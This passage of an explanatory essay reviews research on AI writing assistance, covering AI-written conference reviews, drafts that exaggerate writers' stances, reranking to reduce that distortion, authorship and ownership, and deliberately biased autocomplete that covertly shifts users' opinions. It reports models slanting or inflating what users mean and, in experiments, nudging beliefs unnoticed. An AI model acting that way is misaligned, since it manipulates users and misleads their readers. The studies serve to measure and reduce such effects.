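The third part of the work by Abdulhai and colleagues concerns texts with real consequences, the reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Other researchers score each paper and list its strengths and weaknesses. A review is meant to be the named reviewer's own judgment, although the researchers who submitted the paper don't see the name.

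The AI detector Pangram classified 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. To compare judgments of the same work, Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had both a review classified as fully human and one classified as fully AI-generated. They then used GPT-4o to extract up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

The AI-generated reviews averaged 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the human reviews averaged 4.13. The difference is 0.30 points, or about 7%, although the abstract calls it "a full point".

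The reasons differed more than the scores. Human reviewers listed clarity as a strength in about 17% of reviews and as a weakness in about 14%, compared with about 12% and 6% in AI-generated reviews. The AI-generated reviews praised reproducibility, meaning how easily others could repeat the work, in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for human reviews. This is a relative increase of 136%, but from a low base.

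These results suggest that if many reviewers rely on models, the conference will receive a different mix of reasons than people would give, even where the scores hardly change. They cannot show that a model changed any reviewer's opinion, because nobody knows what the reviewers told the model or whether they had formed a view of the paper. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be busier or less expert than their colleagues, and might have been more generous and less concerned with clarity even without AI. The detector may also have misclassified some reviews.

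### Results on newer models

These experiments did not use the latest models. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the essay trial and small, inexpensive models for the revisions. The newest of the nine models Liu and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4. Larger or more recent models might do better at preserving meaning when asked to.

Van Nuenen's experiment, which used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026, offers some evidence. Each model rewrote the 300 stories under three instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply rewrite it. All three models shifted the stories in the same direction on 13 measures of style, such as sentence length, contractions and first-person pronouns. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not reverse them.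 It did more to stop the models from adding dramatic phrases than to make them keep the writer's contractions and uses of "I".

Most of these measures concern voice, and the stories were not arguments. But the models also cut connecting words such as "because" and replaced explicit reasons with more abstract statements. In a letter to a school board, these changes could make it harder to see why the writer wants a ban, even if it is still clear that she does. The result for connecting words is less certain than the others because it varied more when van Nuenen repeated the same rewrite.

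### Showing each change separately

Another approach is to change how models edit. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that models tend to scatter many small, connected changes through a text and alter its meaning, while human editors usually make self-contained changes that preserve the meaning. A writer can't easily accept only some of the connected changes, because the resulting sentence may be ungrammatical.

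Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to suggest edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. The reward was higher when more of the model's edits passed three automatic tests, which checked that the sentence stayed close in meaning, remained fluent, and showed a pattern of additions and deletions typical of human editors. The model was also rewarded for making the whole argument more appropriate, for example by removing insults or excessive emotional appeals. In automatic and human evaluations, its edits resembled human edits more closely than those of earlier systems did. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were nearly as appropriate as full rewrites.

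The test of meaning again relies on embeddings, so it could fail to detect a change from "I'd lean towards" to "must". Toning down an angry argument can also weaken a stance the writer holds strongly. But the mother would see "must" as a separate suggestion next to her own words, and could reject it and still accept the corrections she wanted.

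## What writers approve and what readers infer about them

If the mother reads her letter carefully before she sends it, she can change "must" herself, however the model tends to write. In five studies run from June 2025 to June 2026, Röttger and colleagues examined how well this check works.

### Editing a draft until it reflects an opinion

For the main study, the researchers recruited 1,501 adults in the UK and gave each of them three political propositions, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens." Participants gave a rating, notes and a paragraph of their own on each proposition. They then saw a version that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o had written from one of these inputs, without other samples of their writing. The researchers asked them to edit this version until they felt it reflected their opinion.

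Writers edited only 23% of the drafts. Because edits were much rarer and smaller than Röttger and colleagues had expected, their main analysis considers only whether a writer changed anything. They report the size of the edits separately.

Participants then chose the text they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone. They strictly preferred the AI version, including any edits, in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, one reason they gave was that it stated their opinion better. They picked their reasons from a list, so "better" could mean more accurately or just more fluently.

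These people were in one respect better prepared than the mother to check a draft, since they had just written at least 100 words on the subject and she had written only two lines of notes. But they had less reason to be careful, because nobody was going to receive the paragraph under their name. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more when they have more at stake. The instructions may also matter, since Baumler and colleagues set a minimum editing time and found measurable changes in style.

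### How readers saw the writers

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing whether AI had helped. They rated the texts and their writers on 29 attributes. They scored 20 of these from 0 to 100, and for others they guessed facts about the writer, such as gender and race. The distortion on each attribute is the difference between ratings for AI-assisted paragraphs and those for paragraphs people wrote alone.

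AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on average. They also seemed more confident and less open to changing their minds, and their writing seemed clearer and more relevant to the issue. Readers thought the writers were more knowledgeable and more positive, and were more likely to think the writers came from a privileged background. The distortions were similar across the three models.

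Drafts from a rating or notes changed readers' impressions more than rewrites of a full paragraph did, and the effect on extremity was largest with notes. That effect averaged 4.5 points across all three inputs and reached 7.4 points in a later study in which every draft came from notes. A plausible reason is that notes list arguments for one side without showing how much weight the writer gives them. A rating of 65, by contrast, indicates to the model that the writer agrees only mildly.

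Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that each change in how they came across would be okay. Writers were most willing to seem clearer and more relevant. They were least willing to seem more extreme or less open to changing their views, yet the texts they had approved made them seem both.

The change in inferred background is harder to judge. A parent who left school early might get a fairer hearing if AI makes her letter read like a graduate's, and earlier researchers have described such effects as a way to reduce inequality. Röttger and colleagues reply that access to AI is unequal, so the benefit may go mostly to people who are already advantaged. They also expect writing to become a weaker sign of competence, and suggest that employers may already distrust written applications for this reason.

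### Warning the writers

Writers may have approved these drafts because they didn't know that AI could distort their views. Röttger and colleagues tested this in the second study with 669 new writers. About 170 saw no warning, and the rest saw one before editing the draft and again before choosing between the two texts. One version of the warning said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another mentioned only the welcome effects, clarity and relevance, and a third listed all four effects.

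Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the drafts and strictly preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time, and none of the warnings had a significant effect on either rate. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers prefer AI text.

The study shows that general warnings don't help much, though with around 160 writers in each warning group, it could have missed a small effect. A writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice when a particular draft does, so a more specific warning might work better. For example, the mother's chatbot could point out that she wrote "leans towards" and the draft uses "must".

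### Asking the model to keep the stance

The third study tested two ways to reduce the exaggeration before writers saw the draft. Each of 769 new writers received one ordinary draft, one from a model with extra instructions, and one that a program had selected from several candidates. All the drafts came from notes, and 2,543 readers rated the results.

The extra instructions, 113 words long, told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, then asked it not to distort the writer's stance. The effect on extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also found that asking models to check their own work for stance drift made little difference unless the models did more reasoning. The third study didn't test instructions combined with more reasoning, so it doesn't rule out a better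 result from a reasoning model.

### Choosing the least distorted draft

Röttger and colleagues call the selection method reranking. It uses two reward models, which the researchers trained on the ratings from the main study:

1. The writing model produces two sets of five candidate paragraphs from the writer's notes.
2. One reward model predicts the stance that readers would see in each candidate, from 0 to 100.
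3. The other predicts, from the notes alone, the stance that readers would have seen in a paragraph by the writer.
4. The program compares how far each prediction is from 50, the point of ambivalence, and picks the candidate with the smallest penalty.

If *s* is the predicted stance of a candidate and *t* is the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph, the calculation is:

difference = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|

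penalty = weight × |difference|

The weight is 0.688 when the candidate is more extreme than the writer's own text would be, and 0.448 otherwise. They reflect the shares of writers in the main study who objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate, respectively.

Suppose the mother's own paragraph would read as 70. A candidate that reads as 76 is 6 points too extreme and gets a penalty of about 4.1. One that reads as 62 is 8 points too moderate but gets a penalty of only about 3.6, so the program would choose it. The formula penalises exaggeration more heavily than understatement. It also measures only distance from the midpoint, so a candidate that reads as 30 would get no penalty, even though it opposes the ban as firmly as she supports it. Such a reversal is unlikely if her notes clearly favour a ban.

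Reranking reduced the effect on extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. This is an average reduction, so the method could still do badly on a particular letter. In tests on new text, the reward models' predictions were off by an average of 6.15 points for finished paragraphs and 9.28 for notes.

Writers strictly preferred the AI version 58.9% of the time with ordinary drafts and 48.8% with reranked ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the drop to side effects of reranking, which also reduced the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each and the gain in apparent knowledge by about 17%.

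Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Reranking reduced distortion more in attributes that were more closely linked to extremity. Readers may take a clear, well-organised argument as a sign of a firm opinion. If so, the mother's letter could make her seem more certain than she is even if it contains no words like "must".

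Röttger and colleagues worry that developers will have little incentive to make less distorting assistants if users prefer the distorting ones. Preference did fall, but writers still strictly preferred almost half of the reranked drafts to their own paragraphs. They also didn't know that the program had picked each draft to match their stance more closely, and some might accept slightly less polished text if they did.

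### Trust and persuasion

The fourth and fifth studies examined whether these impressions affect what readers do and think. Both used paragraphs from the main study for which the model had received notes. Röttger and colleagues left out cases in which writers had strictly preferred their own paragraph, so the writers had judged all the remaining AI versions at least as good as their own. They then selected the 200 remaining pairs in which the AI version had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

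In the fourth study, 802 readers played a trust game. For each paragraph, a reader had 20 pence and could give any amount to its author. Under the stated rules, the author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more was a sign of trust. In fact, the authors didn't make this decision, and readers got back a fixed 1.5 times what they gave.

In the fifth study, 7,996 readers rated their position on a proposition from 0 to 100, read a paragraph about it, and rated their position again. The table shows how much better the AI-assisted paragraphs did than the human ones.

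| Advantage of AI-assisted text | All pairs | Least distorted | Most distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author, out of 20p | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Change in reader's opinion, in points | +1.41 | No significant difference | +2.87 |

Distorted drafts may therefore benefit the mother, since a school board might trust her more and find her letter more convincing. Röttger and colleagues suggest that distortion, not AI assistance alone, causes the extra trust and persuasion. But they selected the most distorted pairs by comparing ratings and did not assign distortion at random. A pair could count as highly distorted because the person's own paragraph was confused and the AI version was clear. Readers would probably trust the clearer version more, even if it made the writer's opinion seem no more extreme.

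The effects could also be larger or smaller outside a study. Members of a school board may already know the mother, can ask her questions and have more reason to judge her accurately. All the participants were in the UK, and the subject was always politics, where people pay close attention to which side someone is on. Readers didn't know when AI had helped, and knowing might change how they react. The three writing models date from 2025, and newer ones might distort people's views differently, especially if they have more information about each user.

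### What approval covers

Under the endorsement account, the participants seem to have made the opinions in these texts their own. They were explicitly told to make the text reflect their opinion, and most thought it already did. But they also said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

These answers don't necessarily conflict. Writers gave their views on exaggeration in general, and some of their own drafts may have contained none. The 4.5-point effect is an average, so it doesn't measure how many people approved a text that misstated their position.

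For those who did, it matters whether they understood how others would read it. Endorsement requires understanding the text, and a person who reads "must" as ordinary politeness towards officials hasn't fully understood what she is telling the board. But requiring her to predict every reader's reaction would be too strict, since people who write their own letters also misjudge how firm they sound.

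Some of the distortions concern facts about the writer rather than her opinions. The letter might make the board think the mother went to university without saying anything false about her education. She could honestly endorse every sentence and still give the board a wrong impression of herself. So the endorsement account can be right about whose opinion the sentences express, even though her approval is a poor guarantee that readers will understand her correctly.

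Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review "offers at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing. They cite Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), who describe in *Reactive Writers* growing evidence that writing with AI can change both the opinions people express and those they hold afterwards. If the draft changes the mother's opinion while she is checking it, she may approve a stronger position than she started with.

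Reviewing a draft still has some value. A writer may correct a false statement or restore a missing exception, even if these edits don't change how extreme she seems. The studies show that asking people to read and approve a draft doesn't remove the average exaggeration, though an individual approved draft may still be accurate.

### Whether the draft says it better

The writers who said the AI version stated their opinion better may also have been right. Someone with a strong opinion might write a timid or muddled paragraph because she finds writing difficult, and then recognise in the AI version what she had been trying to say. The "distortion" would then be a correction, because the researchers compared the AI version with her own text and not with what she believed.

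If this were generally true, AI assistance should have made readers' impressions of the writers more accurate. Röttger and colleagues compared those impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

That is the best evidence against the reply, but it doesn't refute it in every case. Accuracy fell overall, but some people with strong views may have had their position stated more accurately. Writers can also misjudge themselves, particularly on qualities such as knowledge. But a person's own answer is better evidence of how strongly they hold a political opinion than a stranger's guess from one paragraph.

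Writers liked the drafts less when reranking brought the writers' apparent stance closer to what their own paragraphs would have conveyed. They may have missed the clarity of the other drafts, or liked seeming more confident and knowledgeable than they were. A study could separate these motives by offering each writer two equally clear drafts, one as tentative as the writer and one more certain, and asking which stated her opinion better.

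### More extreme or more neutral

These results suggest that AI makes people sound more opinionated. That seems to contradict the essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy users of a model wrote neutral essays more often than people without AI.

A possible explanation is that models intensify a position when the user provides one and hedge when the user doesn't. This is an inference from comparing the studies, neither of which tested it.

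The evidence for the first half is fairly good. In the studies by Röttger and colleagues, the model always received some statement of the writer's position, and human readers found the result more extreme. Liu and colleagues found that models pushed moderate stances towards the extremes more often than they softened strong ones. But that test used models to read the arguments, and a check with human readers on one proposition found that some of the apparent exaggeration came from the model's reading.

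Models don't always intensify the opinions they are given. Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce an essay by a student who thought self-driving cars could be very beneficial "but not right now", along with three models' expansions of it. A Claude Haiku model made the warnings more dramatic, turning the student's statement that many jobs would disappear into "catastrophic job losses across multiple industries". GPT-5-mini kept the view that widespread use was premature, but added a "middle path" of "aggressive, targeted pilots combined with rigorous oversight", which the student had never suggested.

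Abdulhai and colleagues describe a general drift in the revised essays towards support for self-driving cars. This drift also fits poorly with the explanation that models simply strengthen whatever position they receive, since essays against the cars should then have become more firmly opposed. The models' own leanings, or their habit of using more positive language, may sometimes matter more than the position in the text.

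There is much less evidence for the second half. Participants in the essay trial could ask the model anything, and the paper doesn't report how many heavy users told it their own opinions. One participant asked an open question and got a noncommittal reply, which shows that a model can hedge, but one exchange can't explain the result for the whole group.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, the researchers created the neutral stance by telling the model to argue for neutrality, which is different from giving it no stance. A user who writes "I'm undecided, and here is why" has likewise given the model a position. The neutral stance therefore isn't evidence about users who write only "write about phone bans" and give no position.

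There are other ways to reconcile the studies. In the essay trial, people without firm opinions may have been more likely to rely heavily on the model. The topics also differed, since "it depends" is a more natural answer to whether money leads to happiness than to whether the government should require vaccinations. The studies also measured different things. Röttger and colleagues had people rate strength and confidence on scales, while in the essay trial GPT-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral. An essay that firmly says money brings happiness only up to a certain income could count as neutral and still make its writer seem confident.

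Researchers could test this explanation directly by recording people's opinions and then randomly choosing whether to give them to the model. Everyone would use the same model on the same propositions, and human readers would judge the drafts. If the explanation is right, drafts that start from an opinion should seem firmer than the person, and drafts that start from a bare topic should seem more neutral. As an early check on a related point, researchers could use the published data from Röttger and colleagues to see whether writers who rated their agreement near 50 still seemed ambivalent after a model wrote for them.

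Until someone runs such a test, the mother has reason to check a draft for both errors. If she tells the chatbot that she favours a ban, the draft may overstate how sure she is. If she asks only for a letter about phones in schools, she may get a balanced discussion that doesn't tell the board she wants a ban.

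## Whether writers feel the text is theirs and come to agree with it

The mother can check a draft against her own opinion only if reading the draft doesn't change that opinion. Researchers have tested whether AI assistance changes what writers believe and, mostly in separate experiments, whether writers feel the text is theirs.

### Signing a postcard the AI wrote

In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to pretend they were visiting New York and to produce four postcards for a friend. Each participant wrote one postcard alone. For another, they could change up to 30 words of a text by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Of the other two, one was a text they picked from three by GPT-3, and one was the only GPT-3 text they were offered. They then posted all four on a blog-style website with an empty box for the author's name.

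Draxler and colleagues asked participants "To whom should this text belong?", with answers on a scale from "me" to "AI". Participants tended to place the AI-assisted postcards towards the AI end, and the chance to edit made no significant difference. Yet for each assisted postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most of the others signed their own names. The researchers call this combination the AI Ghostwriter Effect.

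Most participants weren't necessarily being dishonest. People sign a postcard to show who sent it, even if someone else chose the words. One participant thought AI help needed no label "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text", which is close to the endorsement account. The ownership question is also ambiguous, since someone might say a text should belong to the AI because the AI deserves the credit. And the postcards described a trip nobody had taken, so they contained no real experiences or opinions for the participants to own.

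### A human ghostwriter named Sasha

In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 new participants two ready-made postcards each. They told the participants that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter named Sasha had written the other, both using samples of the participant's writing. In fact, GPT-3 had written all the postcards, and the only personal detail was the participant's name or pseudonym.

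Participants felt slightly more ownership when they thought the AI had written the postcard than when they thought a person had. Of the 96 participants, 71 named the AI as an author, while 79 named Sasha, the human ghostwriter. Many saw the AI as a tool, like a word processor, but thought Sasha had feelings and had earned recognition. In ordinary ghostwriting, however, clients pay a person to go unnamed, and a few participants made that point, saying that ghostwriters "do this for a living".

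The difference in credit is less certain than Draxler and colleagues suggest. It may be real, but their counts are weak evidence for it. They report a highly significant result with a test value of 31.92, but the test they name, McNemar's, can't give a value above 8 when the two totals differ by only eight people.

The difference between the two studies is much larger, with the share of people who named the AI for ready-made postcards rising from 23% in the first to 74% in the second. Participants in the second study chose from a list of possible authors that included "AI" and "GPT-3", so many people in the first study may have left out the AI because they had only an empty box to fill in. The mother's situation is more like the first study, because nothing in a letter to a school board prompts her to list who wrote it.

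### Why matching a writer's style might matter

Draxler and colleagues also tested personalization in the first study. Everyone answered 18 questions about themselves and supplied five texts they had written. For half the participants, the researchers used this material to train GPT-3 further. The other half received texts from the ordinary model but believed it was personalized too.

The personalized postcards were measurably closer to the participants' own writing, but the two groups reported about the same sense of ownership. With only about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect. The researchers calculated that the results were only 2.4 times as likely if personalization had no effect on ownership as if it had one.

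Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, did find a difference. They had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. In the assisted tasks, GPT-4o suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. Half the participants had submitted a writing sample, from which the model identified five features, such as tone and formality, to follow in its suggestions.

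Zhang and colleagues measured ownership by averaging four ratings, from 1 to 7, of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. Ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Matching the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points, less than half of the average loss.

Without a sample of the writer's prose, the suggestions often used phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", and some sounded more confident than the sentences around them. With a sample, they were more likely to keep the writer's level of formality and rhythm, and sometimes the writer's hedges.

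The two studies may disagree simply because the second was larger and used a better model. But the task also differed. A writer can easily see whether a suggestion fits between two of her own sentences, while a complete AI postcard contains none of her sentences to compare it with. Asking whom a postcard should belong to may also not have measured the personal connection that Zhang and colleagues asked about.

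Another possibility is that supplying a writing sample increased writers' sense of ownership. In the postcard study, everyone supplied samples and believed that the model had used them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, only the group with matched style supplied samples and believed this. Those writers may have felt more ownership because they had contributed to the tool, whether or not the suggestions sounded like them. A study could separate the two explanations by collecting samples from every writer but using them for only half of the writers.

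AI suggestions made up about 30% of the assisted texts overall, and writers also accepted more of them when the model matched their style, which raised the share by about five percentage points. A person can therefore feel more ownership of a text that contains less of her own wording. If the mother's chatbot imitated her better, she might feel that the letter was hers even if the word "must" in it still came from the model.

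The finding that writers feel less ownership is the better supported of the original findings. Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of text, so their exact figures are uncertain, but they also cite a 2025 study by Joshi and Vogel in which AI assistance lowered ownership and longer prompts partly restored it. The evidence that people don't name the AI is older and more limited, since it comes from postcards people signed in 2022, when few had ever had to decide whether to mention a chatbot.

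### An assistant that takes a side

Writers may come to agree with a text's opinions even when they feel little ownership of it. The evidence for this comes from the experiments on belief, which tested suggestions that appear during writing but not complete drafts.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people in the United States reply to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The suggestions appeared in grey about a second and a half after a writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word or keep typing.

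A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without help to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of the assistant's effect. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was largest on people who finished quickly, but the assistant also affected those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

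In a survey afterwards, 35% of participants who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Across all the answers, each assistant moved opinions towards its side by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

The posts themselves moved by about half a standard deviation. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many posts leaned further towards the assistant's side than their writers did. Some people probably came to agree with what they posted, while others only partly believed it.

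Few participants noticed the bias. When the assistant's suggestions opposed their views, 30% denied that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% when the suggestions supported their views. Most also didn't think the assistant had changed their argument.

The experiment covered one subject, which the researchers chose because few people have entrenched views on it. They didn't ask participants for their opinions in advance, in case people felt bound to stick to their answers. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but without those earlier opinions the experiment can't measure how much any one person's opinion changed.

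### Newer models and more divisive issues

Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed several of these limits in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and the table compares them with the earlier experiment.

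| | Jakesch and colleagues | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Subject | Social media | Standardized testing | Death penalty, felon voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Opinion recorded beforehand | No | No | Yes, weeks earlier |
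| Additional test | – | Reading a list of the AI's arguments | Warnings about bias |
| Change in opinion | About 0.2 standard deviations | Nearly half a point on a five-point scale | Towards the AI's side; no such change without AI |

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* includes an example in which a participant began, "In my view". The assistant's suggested continuation was that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer could accept that sentence with one key and would then have to decide what to write next.

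On the survey, 1 meant "no" to a proposition, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "yes". An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved one step towards the AI's position, or that a few moved a long way while most did not move.

The first experiment included a group who read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing alone. Their opinions moved less than those of people who saw the suggestions while writing. New information can therefore explain only part of the effect, unless people paid more attention to arguments that appeared one at a time.

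Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Self-selection would usually make this comparison unreliable, but Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have started out further from the AI's position, and the comparison would tend to understate the effect.

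In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people to be careful because the AI would be, or had been, biased.

Science News says the warning resembled the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If it was that general, it gave writers little help in spotting a slanted suggestion. Röttger and colleagues also gave general warnings to people editing whole drafts, and those made no significant difference either. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might need to appear beside the biased suggestion, while the person is deciding what to do with it.

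The later experiments reproduced the main 2023 finding with newer models and on five more issues, including some on which many people already have firm views. People again failed to notice the bias. But four of the six researchers had worked on the 2023 study, so this is not an independent replication.

### Reacting to suggestions

Bhat and colleagues studied how this influence works during writing. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed each one while playing back a recording of the session. The recording showed the text as it was written, the assistant's suggestions and the participant's response to each suggestion. The team also analysed 1,291 sessions from a larger dataset.

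Bhat and colleagues start from a standard psychological account of writing, in which a writer searches her memory for an idea, puts it into words, writes them down and then evaluates the result. When participants saw suggestions on the screen, they often began evaluating them before they had finished working out their own idea. They asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion and then built on it. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

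Suppose the mother types, "Phones in class are a problem because", and pauses. She was about to describe her son, but the assistant suggests a sentence about bullying. She agrees that bullying is bad, so she accepts the suggestion and adds an example. Her next paragraph is about bullying, which wasn't in her notes, although she approved every word and wrote some of it herself.

This would also explain why the interviewed writers felt fully in control. They could reject or edit anything, and often did. But they focused on whether to accept the idea in front of them and paid less attention to the ideas they might have had without it.

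The data from the larger set of sessions support this account. When suggestions raised a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this link may reflect what the writer already intended to say, because the assistant bases its suggestions on what she has typed so far. If she was already about to write about bullying, the assistant may only have suggested it before she got to it.

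### How writing something can lead to believing it

Reactive writing explains how an opinion gets into a text but not why the writer comes to believe it. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations from psychology:

- **Self-perception:** people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. The mother sees that she has argued for a strict ban and concludes that she must favour one.
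- **Cognitive dissonance:** people dislike holding an opinion that conflicts with what they have just done. She feels the mismatch between the letter and her milder view, and moves her view to match.
- **Biased scanning:** arguments that someone has just considered come to mind more easily. When she next thinks about phones, she remembers several reasons for a ban and few against it.

Biased scanning most easily explains the results for people who accepted no suggestions, since they had still read and considered the arguments. The other two explanations could also apply to them if the suggestions influenced the sentences they typed themselves. Jakesch and colleagues thought self-perception could play a part, and noted that the 2023 posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the arguments had gradually won people over, the lean should have grown as they wrote. None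 of the experiments was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

If people infer their views from what they seem to have written, as self-perception theory suggests, they might do so more readily when the words sound like their own. Matching a writer's style could then make a model's opinions more persuasive, as well as making its sentences feel more like the writer's. The studies described here didn't test this. Those on ownership didn't record changes of opinion, and those on belief didn't vary how closely the suggestions matched each writer's style.

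### How large and how lasting the shifts are

The measured shifts in belief are modest, and they came from a single session with an assistant that researchers had deliberately made one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. An ordinary writing tool probably has weaker and less consistent leanings, so one session with it should have less effect. But people use such tools every day, and the effect could build up.

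Whether these shifts in opinion build up depends on how long each one lasts, which the experiments didn't test. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task but measured only its short-term effect. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary.

Naaman told Science News that changing the views of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. A tool with a small average effect could change that many views if millions of people used it. But the changes would have to last until polling day and be large enough to alter votes. A half-point shift on a survey taken minutes after writing an essay isn't evidence of either.

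It's also unclear how far the results apply to a complete ghostwritten draft. Someone who asks for a whole letter reads it in one go, much like the participants who read a list of arguments and changed their opinions less. But she also signs the letter and sends it to people who may hold her to it, and that commitment might make her more likely to shift her opinion toward the letter's.

### Whether an adopted opinion is the writer's own

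Suppose the mother starts out mildly in favour of a ban, writes her letter with an assistant that leans towards strict rules, and by the end believes that the board "must" ban phones. If a board member asks whether she means what she wrote, she can truthfully say yes. But she might have written a milder letter on her own.

The strict view is hers under the endorsement account, just as if a newspaper article had changed her mind, but not under the origin account. A newspaper reader, though, usually knows that somebody is trying to persuade her and can allow for it, whereas most participants who used a biased assistant thought it was balanced. This difference can't be the whole problem, because people who knew about the bias in advance shifted their views just as much.

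It matters more whether she has gained a reason for the stricter view. She has gained one if she tested a suggestion against what she knows, as the milder origin account requires. If she became stricter only because she watched herself type strict sentences, she has learned nothing new about phones. Both changes would look the same on a survey. Until researchers know which mechanism causes most of these changes, they can't say how many opinions people adopt without gaining a reason for them.

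In the 2023 experiment, which assigned people to groups at random, about ten more people in every hundred said that social media is good when the assistant had argued for it than when there was no assistant. Nothing about social media differed between the two groups. Chance affects many ordinary opinions too, but often by giving people different evidence. The mother's view of phones depends partly on having a son who can't put his down, which is relevant to the question. The writing tool's setting is irrelevant to it, and the opposite setting would have given her equally fluent arguments for the other side.

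The view can still become hers. If she holds it a week later, can give reasons for it, and keeps it after learning about the tool's bias, its origin matters much less. The participants who learned about the bias after writing kept their new opinions, but this was a weak test. They had only just finished writing, and if they were like most participants, they didn't think the assistant had influenced them, so they would have seen nothing to reconsider.

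If the mother's stricter view fades within a few days, the letter will mislead a board that reads it the following month, even though it was sincere the evening it was written. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so he knows the original idea was his. Her two lines of notes can serve the same purpose. If she rereads them the next morning and finds that the letter is firmer, she can ask herself what she has learned since she wrote them.

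## How readers react when AI use is disclosed

Suppose the mother softens "must", restores the medical exception and now agrees with every sentence in her letter. If she added a line at the bottom truthfully saying that a chatbot wrote the first draft, some board members would probably think less of her.

### Ratings before and after disclosure

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, measured this kind of loss with 261 people in Japan. They used 18 short texts, three for each of six purposes: persuading, interacting with others, reflecting on oneself, describing, exploring an idea and imagining. Each participant read four texts and rated each author on qualities such as trustworthiness and caring. Participants then learned what share of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, saw those sentences highlighted,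 and rated the author again. The analysis covers 990 of these evaluations.

The percentages were false. GPT-4o had written every text, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random. The text stayed the same between the two ratings, so its quality can't explain why the ratings changed.

Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability all fell, and fell further as the stated share of AI text rose. The table shows the estimated drop on a seven-point scale, per question, for three of the six purposes, calculated from the paper's coefficients. The estimates appear to apply to texts with an average share of AI writing and readers with average knowledge of AI.

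| Quality of the author | Describing | Persuading | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| Caring | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Competence | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Likability | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.12 |

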